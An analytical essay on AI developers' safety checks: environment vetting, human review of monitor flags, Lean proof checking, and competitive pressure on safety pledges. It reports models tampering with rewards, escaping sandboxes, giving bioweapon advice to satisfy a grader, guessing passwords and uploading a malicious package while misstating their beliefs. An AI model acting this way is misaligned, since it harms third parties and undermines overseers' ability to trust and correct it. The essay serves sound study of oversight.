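Anthropic paused in spring 2026, when it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Its vetting system had grown from a handful of classifiers, at the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, to an automated review of every environment before and during training, and a person had to rule on each environment it flagged.

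The company had also found that some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced this to configuration errors, and discovered other problems in code that had become messy.

During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward had to meet an agreed specification. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process. It had flagged over 10% of the environments, and these had to be repaired and then pass the new review before returning to training.

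Part of the problem was that human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

This weakness arises partly because the reviewers judge only what an automated monitor flags, so they can't find anything it missed. If the monitor catches 80% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of its correct flags, the developer fixes only 72%. The reviewers do save engineers from chasing false alarms. The people who noticed the login-screen problem could do better because they were reading the training records themselves.

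### What the freeze cost and what it prevented

Anthropic gives no figure for how much the freeze slowed development. *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If the freeze had delayed all progress by a full month, which is a rough upper limit, the best model at any later date would handle tasks about 16% shorter than it otherwise would (1 − 2^(−1/4)).

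The actual loss was probably smaller. Anthropic froze changes to the environments but could presumably keep training on those it had not flagged. Engineers would have had to do much of the repair work eventually. Part of the month also went to replacing bad software, so not all of it can be attributed to human review.

The benefit of human review is harder to estimate. Anthropic believes that environments which allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that it had found to be hackable through monitoring or review. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other computer systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

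This is good evidence that hackable environments can do serious harm, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the freeze. Anthropic trained the experimental model on a concentrated set of bad environments, but such environments made up a small part of the normal mix. Some of the environments it flagged in April were merely broken. Anthropic says only that it suspects its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in that control may have contributed to the incidents that did happen.

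The freeze also left a good deal undone, since about half of Mythos 5.1's computer-use environments later turned out to be flawed. (Some of these may have been new.) The month bought a better process and a partial clean-up. That still seems a reasonable trade for a delay of a few weeks at most, given how badly the experimental model behaved. (Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments again for several weeks after the summer's incidents.)

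### How many reviewers would it take?

Monitoring agents creates a steadier demand for reviewers than vetting environments does. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and a monitor flags 0.5% of them for a person to read. The number of eight-hour shifts needed is

shifts = actions × share flagged × minutes per flag / 480.

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, 5,000 flags a day take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. About 35 reviewers would have to be on duty around the clock. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reviews would cost about $30 million a year. A leading developer could probably afford that more easily than it could find enough people able to judge a frontier model's work.

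Most of their time would go on false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the million actions are really harmful and that the monitor catches 90 of them. Reviewers would find one real problem in every 56 flags, at a cost of about nine hours' work each. The developer could shorten the queue by reading only a random sample of flags or by using a more precise monitor:

| Approach | Flags read per day | Shifts per day | Harmful actions found |
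|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 5,000 | 104 | 90 |
| Read a random tenth of the flags | 500 | 10.4 | 9 on average |
| Flag only 0.05% of actions and still catch 90 | 500 | 10.4 | 90 |

These figures assume that reviewers judge every flag correctly. The more precise monitor is clearly better, but it has to cut false alarms from 4,910 a day to 410 without missing any additional harmful actions, which may take a much more capable model or more computation per action.

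Sampling works better for faults that recur. If a fault causes k flags and a developer reads a share s of all flags, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Reading a tenth of the flags gives a 10% chance of catching a fault that appears once, but an 88% chance of catching one that appears 20 times. A developer can therefore use sampling to discover that its agents have picked up a bad habit, but can't rely on it to stop a single theft of the model's weights.

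Actual volumes can be far larger than in this example. Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access began with a simple scan that flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude read the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 770 working years at ten minutes each.

An individual agent is delayed more by waiting for a reviewer than by the time the reviewer spends reading. If 0.5% of actions are flagged, an agent that takes 200 actions would trigger one flag on average. If reviewers work only office hours, an agent that triggers a flag in the evening may sit idle until morning. To keep waits short, a developer has to employ more reviewers than the average load requires, because flags can arrive in bursts.

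### Can people judge work beyond their own skill?

All this assumes that reviewers usually judge correctly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could judge an AI model's answers in fields they didn't know. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

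In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 answers online. Half of them also got suggestions from the model on what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, again no better than accepting every answer. The freelancers rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

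This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who expects a model to be right may look for supporting evidence and stop once they find it. In the first experiment, showing people the model's arguments for both answers improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

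The participants were not specialists, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, far weaker than today's. A company's engineers know much more about its code than a freelancer knows about surgery. But people's advantage over models shrinks as the models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. They also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding a person typically improved results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and made them worse when the AI was better.

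Specialists can also put too much trust in a model's account of itself. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the internet it could reach was simulated. In its first report, Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. The company later reran the model from points within the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and found that it often continued anyway. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. It attributes the early mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors in a later test, so replacing the human reviewers with a model might not have helped.

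Reviewers' AI assistants could make this problem worse. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the assistant comes from the same family as the model that wrote the code, the reviewer may miss the same errors the model did.

### Where human review is worth the delay

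Human review is most worthwhile when one decision affects a great deal of later work. If a person spends an hour reviewing a training environment that the model then attempts 10,000 times, the review works out to about a third of a second per attempt. An overlooked flaw could shape the model's behaviour well beyond that environment. Spending ten minutes reviewing a single reversible agent action is much less worthwhile.

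A person's approval is also worth waiting for on the few irreversible actions that a developer holds for checking. If there are 20 of these a day and two people each spend an hour on every one, the developer needs five eight-hour shifts of review a day. If there are many more, reviewers may start approving actions without reading them.

People can usefully check a more skilled model when the question is what somebody wanted. The person who designed a computer-use task, for example, knows without any special skill whether the model was supposed to guess a password. People can also label the random samples a developer needs to correct an AI checker's scores, without holding up other work.

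The case for human review is weaker for routine code changes with good automated tests. A reviewer who approves a change without comment can add hours of waiting and very little scrutiny, so developers might do better to let tests and an AI reviewer handle most of these changes and have people read a few of them carefully.

Review is hardest when no available reviewer fully understands an important piece of technical work. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that another 20 minutes of reading may raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. Reviewers will probably do better if they have time to run an experiment whose result they can interpret, as Anthropic did when it reran Mythos 5 with different evidence.

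## When can formal proof replace a capable checker?

A formal proof can replace a capable checker when someone can state exactly what the work must achieve. A simple program can then check work that no available reviewer understands.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker has a short list of rules and tests whether each step of a proof follows from them. Suppose S(n) means "the number after n", and the rules for addition are a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b). A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 uses the second rule twice and the first rule once:

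2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

A proof checker only has to match each step to a rule, whatever the author's reason for choosing that step. A longer proof takes more time to check but no more skill. Weaker checkers often accepted stronger models' wrong answers because those answers read well, but a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how convincing an argument sounds.

The part of the program that applies the rules is called the kernel. One teaching example, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, has a 234-line checker. Lean, the proof system behind the AI-written results below, has a bigger kernel, which van Doorn (2025) tentatively estimated at about 20,000 lines.

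Even that is tiny compared with some of the proofs it checks. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, written with Anthropic's Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

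### What Lean settled in autumn 2026, and what it left to people

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some setting of n on-off switches meets a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. It held that every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

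2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is.

Lean confirmed that every step of the formal proofs was valid. This is valuable because experts can take a long time to find a mistake in a difficult proof. A serious error in László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks went unnoticed for 14 months, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

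But Lean checks the theorem in the file, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)² where its paper has log log n, so it covers a slightly slower algorithm. The formal theorem still refutes the hypothesis, because the exponent eventually falls below cn, but someone had to compare the two formulas to know that.

Both companies' Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers counted steps on a model of an ordinary computer. By early November, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, had reported additional machine checks, written by Claude agents, that closed this gap. Toledo notes that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

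Anthropic had AI models compare its formal proof with its paper, and other instances of the models that wrote the proof reviewed it. This comparison was the one step that Lean couldn't check, and the models checking it were likely to share the author's misunderstandings. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which is separate evidence that the hypothesis is false.

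The next month, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a sum of products of entries from an n-by-n table of numbers. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent needs at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations. OpenAI proved a similar bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial n^k, which equals exp(k log n), so no polynomial-size circuit can compute the permanent.

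A reader of the formal statement has to check how it defines a circuit and circuit size, and which number systems it covers. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, for example, the permanent is the same as the determinant, a similar formula that small circuits can compute, so a theorem about every number system needs a different formula for those systems.

Some misstatements make a theorem false, so Lean rejects any attempted proof. This would have happened if Anthropic had claimed that the permanent was hard in those systems too. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the definition of a circuit accidentally left out some useful circuits, Lean could accept a proof that established less than the paper claimed.

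### How much is left to read?

Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. The Riemann hypothesis was especially favourable because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof about a day after its release. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several kernels accepted the proof.

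Other statements take much longer to read. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. A reader only has to check the definitions that matter, but these take up about 5,600 lines and require specialist knowledge. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

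That ratio fits an estimate from the paper Lean Atlas, which *Why Lean?* (2026) summarises. Lean Atlas estimates that 95% to 99% of a formal project needs no human review if people trust Lean and Mathlib. That would make review 20 to 100 times as efficient if every line took equally long to read, but definitions probably take longer than average.

Short formal statements can be wrong too. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that lets the numbers be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A model rewarded for proving or disproving this version could earn full marks without doing any interesting mathematics.

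Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a developer that counted every paper with accepted Lean code as verified would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

### When the author wants to fool the checker

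Training rewards a model for exploiting any flaw in its grader, and proof checkers have flaws. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian reports that Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report that isolated it.

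The bug let a malicious program prove anything, including a contradiction. Nanoda did not have the same bug, so running both kernels would have exposed the false disproof. But Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit this bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges. Different checkers protect well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to trigger a bug in every checker, but less well against an author who can study them all. Even so, that author must find another bug for each kernel added.

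The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel, and confirms that it proves that theorem using only permitted assumptions. The user still has to trust the kernel, the sandbox and whoever wrote the theorem.

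People can also verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* describes a Lean kernel written in Lean, so that its developers can prove properties of it. Many people can test the same kernel for years, which is hard to do with an AI grader that a developer replaces every few months.

### What verified software has cost

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that controls which memory and devices each program may use. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of C code behaved as specified. The proof took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code.

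Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Roughly 9 of those 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The other 11 were specific to seL4, five times the effort of designing and writing it. Klein and colleagues estimated that building and proving a similar kernel again would take about 8 person-years. The original proof also relied on unproven assumptions, including that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

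AI has begun to take over the work of writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Dafny and Verus also have automatic solvers that fill in many of the steps, which makes proofs easier to write but means the user has to trust a larger proof checker.

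These rates are surely out of date. In June 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) complained that no AI would produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about the class P. In August, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean certificate. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the stated computing cost as about $2,000 for all ten. In October, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Lean proofs.

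The Riemann proof would have taken 1,700 person-years at the seL4 project's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year. The comparison is loose because AI-written proofs can be very wordy. Anthropic's formal proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 73,000 lines, while 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports 440,000 for OpenAI's. Mathematical results are also an imperfect guide to the effort of verifying a large codebase that changes often, since each change may require new proofs.

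Writing the specification may now be harder than proving that a program meets it. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, but the developer specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

In *Verina*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested models on writing specifications as well as code and proofs. The best model got only about half of its specifications right. Models have improved since then, but there is still reason to be careful about letting one model write both a program and its specification. If the model misunderstands the request, it may make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed.

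### Nobody can yet specify honesty or harmlessness

A developer has all of its model's weights, and so a complete mathematical description of the model, which means it could in principle prove theorems about the model's outputs. But it is hard to state a theorem that would mean "this model is honest". An honest model doesn't assert what it believes to be false, so the theorem would need a definition of belief in terms of the model's internal activity, and there is no such definition that researchers accept.

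Proving that an agent will do no harm is harder still, because it requires a definition of harm and a way to predict the effects of the agent's actions. A developer could instead prove a simpler claim, such as that the agent never sends a command on a forbidden list, but the agent might do the same damage with permitted commands.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People could then inspect the assumptions and leave the proof to a machine.

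They argue that tests can't provide this kind of assurance, because a developer can try only a small share of the situations a powerful system might meet. A proof can cover all the situations in the world model. The model can allow for a range of outcomes rather than predict exactly what will happen, and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, so a proof holds in the physical world only as far as its model describes that world accurately. For example, to prove that a machine for making DNA to order will never produce anything harmful to people, a developer would need a model of how arbitrary DNA sequences affect the human body, and biologists have nothing close to one. Even with a perfect model, the developer would also need accurate measurements of the starting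 conditions.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in 2025 that the approach doesn't depend on a complete simulation of the world or on absolute certainty. This is a fair answer for narrower systems. A developer could prove, without a model of the body, that the DNA machine refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers. But the proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen, which a capable AI system might be able to design.

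The proofs of autumn 2026 strengthen one part of the proposal by showing that AI can now write proofs on a scale that recently looked impractical. They do much less to address Dickson's main objection, which is to the world model, because mathematicians had already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant and could state it without measuring anything.

### What a developer could specify now

Parts of AI development take place almost entirely inside computers, where engineers designed the rules and can write them down. Formal proof looks most practical for these:

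| Part of development | What a developer could prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Code inside cannot read or change anything outside | Hardware faults, and whether staff set up the sandbox as assumed |
| Access to model weights | Only approved accounts can read them | Whether the approved list is right, and what those accounts do |
| Mathematics grader | It rewards only valid proofs of the set theorem | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
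| Coding grader | It rewards only programs that meet the specification | Anything missing from the specification |

The sandbox is a good candidate for formal proof because a single flaw in it can undo many other precautions, as when Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. Murray and colleagues proved something similar for the seL4 kernel in 2013. They showed that, with a suitable configuration, the kernel stops programs from passing information to each other except through permitted channels. The proof doesn't cover timing leaks, where one program infers something from how long another takes.

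What the developer connects to the sandbox also matters. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package during a cybersecurity test, the test environment had access to the real internet. A proof about the sandbox software alone would not have prevented the upload. The developer would have to prove that the whole configuration, including the network settings, blocked outside connections, and prove it again whenever someone changed the settings.

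Formal proof is already in commercial use for access control. Lean (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business among its industrial users, and Amazon has modelled Cedar, its language for writing access rules, in Lean. It has proved, for example, that Cedar denies a request unless some rule explicitly permits it. An AI developer could use similar proofs to ensure that no agent can reach the model's weights or switch off its monitor without a person's approval.

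Graders are easiest to build for mathematics. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) pairs each graduate-level problem with a Lean statement and accepts only proofs that pass Lean's checker. Lean's public leaderboard grades submissions with the comparator tool and has people review new problems before adding them. A developer could vet training problems the same way, since one review of a statement covers every later attempt to prove it.

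Coding graders need more care, because ordinary programs rarely come with a complete specification. A developer could start with functions that have a clear purpose, such as sorting, compressing files or checking permissions. For a compression program, it could require that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. It would also have to require that compression makes files smaller in typical cases, or a program that returned every file unchanged would pass.

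None of this would have fixed the training environments that opened on a login screen but didn't give the model a password. The model guessed "admin123" and finished the task, so a grader proved to reward only finished tasks would still have rewarded it. The developer could add a rule against using login details that the task didn't supply, and a program could enforce it by checking the records, but only after someone noticed that the model was guessing passwords.

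## Will developers keep paying for such checks while rivals do not?

Every check described so far uses computing power or staff time, or slows the developer down. A rival that skips them can use those resources to build a better model or release one earlier. A developer may therefore drop a check it believes in to avoid falling behind rivals that don't use it.

### Why skipping can pay whatever the rival does

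Suppose two developers each decide whether to pay for thorough checking. The table shows one developer's payoff in invented units, counting everything the developer cares about. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | 8 | 3 |
| Developer skips | 10 | 5 |

A developer that skips the checks earns 10 instead of 8 if its rival checks, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival skips too. Skipping earns more either way, so both developers skip and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies that want to slow down but fear doing so alone.

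Trusting the rival to check doesn't make checking the better choice. If the developer thinks the rival will check with probability p, checking is worth 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p. Skipping is worth 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p, which is 2 more for every value of p.

The risk of an incident can make checking the better choice. Suppose a developer that skips the checks takes on an expected loss of c. Skipping then earns 10 − c or 5 − c, and checking is better in both cases once c is above 2. If skipping makes an incident 10 percentage points more likely, and the incident would cost the developer 20, c is exactly 2. Damage to other people counts towards c only if the developer pays for it. If outsiders bear half of the damage, an incident has to be twice as harmful before checking is better.

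Developers also compete repeatedly, so each could check until the other skips, then never check again. Let δ be the chance of another round. Checking forever is worth 8/(1 − δ). Skipping now is worth 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ), because the developer gets 10 once and 5 in each later round. Checking is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more.

This assumes each company notices immediately when the other skips a check. If noticing takes one extra round, δ has to be at least 0.63. The threat is weak for most of the checks in question, because rivals can see a late release but not whether a company vetted its training environments with one model or three.

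### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first circulated in 2013, treats AI development as a race with one winner. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, using the winner's s, and a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much a team minds a rival winning.

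Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). If the runner-up instead wins by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, it can expect about s − Δ, which is better for it when s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore can't set its safety above Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and a maximally hostile rival (e = 1), that limit is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6.

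Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even their own. A team that knows it is only slightly behind also knows how little safety it would have to give up to win. (This concerns information about capability. Seeing each other's safety measures is what makes cooperation possible in the repeated game.)

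The model fits a final race to a decisive technology better than the current market, where several companies release new AI systems every few months and all keep customers. It also leaves out incidents that hurt one company while the others carry on.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agree that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but argue that companies and governments can change the incentives. Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other to cooperate, gain more if they all do, and lose less if they cooperate and others don't. It is also easier when a company gains less from cutting corners alone, and when all companies do badly if they all cut corners.

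These change p and the four numbers in the table. Suppose customers avoid a company that cuts corners while its rival doesn't, so that skipping alone earns 7 instead of 10. Skipping is now worth 5 + 2p and checking is still worth 3 + 5p, so checking is better if p is above two-thirds. The better choice now depends on how much a developer trusts its rival to check, which made no difference in the original game.

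### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best evidence that competition erodes safety commitments comes from Anthropic, which has made many of them. Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. It says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is close to the case in which one developer checks alone and gets 3.

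The change was less drastic than it sounds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards but changed its default for future ones. It used to start from strong safeguards and relax them if rivals lagged, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast of what its rivals would do.

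The old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new threshold, because doing so could have forced a very costly pause. A developer in that position has a reason to prefer a lenient checker. Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

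Some promises in Anthropic's new policy depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, choosing only as much safety as its lead allows. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards, delaying if necessary.

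Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a developer is most tempted to skip the checks. In that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. That situation may not be far off, since the company said in November that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

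Another clause could help diverse checking spread. It commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could do so at similar or lower cost. If OpenAI showed that a checker from another model family greatly reduced its risks, Anthropic would have to try to match that result, though it would not necessarily have to delay anything.

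### Clauses that let safeguards follow a rival's down

Other companies' safety policies also take competitors into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. These were Anthropic (whose clause has since changed), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy is among the most explicit. If another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to disclose publicly that it has done so and to stay more protective than the other company.

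The reasoning is sometimes sensible. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give them protects fewer people. But Williams and colleagues note that a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, so outsiders will tend to underestimate them. Internal checks are particularly hard to see from outside, and a company could easily and wrongly conclude that a rival skips them.

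The argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. An agent that breaks into another company's systems does the same damage no matter how careless a rival is, and harm from bad advice grows with the number of people who receive it. A developer therefore can't justify dropping its monitoring of agents by pointing to a competitor that has none.

Williams and colleagues worry that standards could slip gradually as each company accepts an increase in risk that looks small next to what its rivals are already doing. Seven increases of 10%, each too small for anyone to consider meaningful, would nearly double total risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Clauses that let companies do this permit a race to the bottom but don't prove that one is under way, since a company may never use them.

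### The pauses after the summer incidents

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. People who know the industry well evidently believe that they are in something like the game above. (Signing cost the companies very little, and a company could also cite the letter as a reason not to slow down alone.)

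Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without any agreement. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, and product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

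The version of the game with incident costs predicts this reasonably well. Both companies had just learned what an incident could cost them, and both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses were also limited. Anthropic stopped only its higher-risk training environments, and most had resumed by the time it disclosed the pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, called the changes a good first step but wanted slowdowns that are predictable and verifiable, "not just ad hoc decisions".

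Restraint does little for cooperation if nobody else knows about it, even when the developer gives up a lot. Anthropic announced its pause only afterwards, so the pause could do little at the time to reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down as well.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as a reaction to damage already done. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, and has paused general releases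 of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

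These figures are compatible because Amodei compared the delay with the gap between companies' models, while the AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the January run can use better methods than the November run would have, which recovers most of the lost time. Neither figure measures the gain in safety, which is the main reason for the delay. Six weeks of security work could make the next model much safer while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities appear.

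The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its long-term progress. It will probably launch the next model later and lose some sales, but that model may be better. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that a company will accept a large competitive loss.

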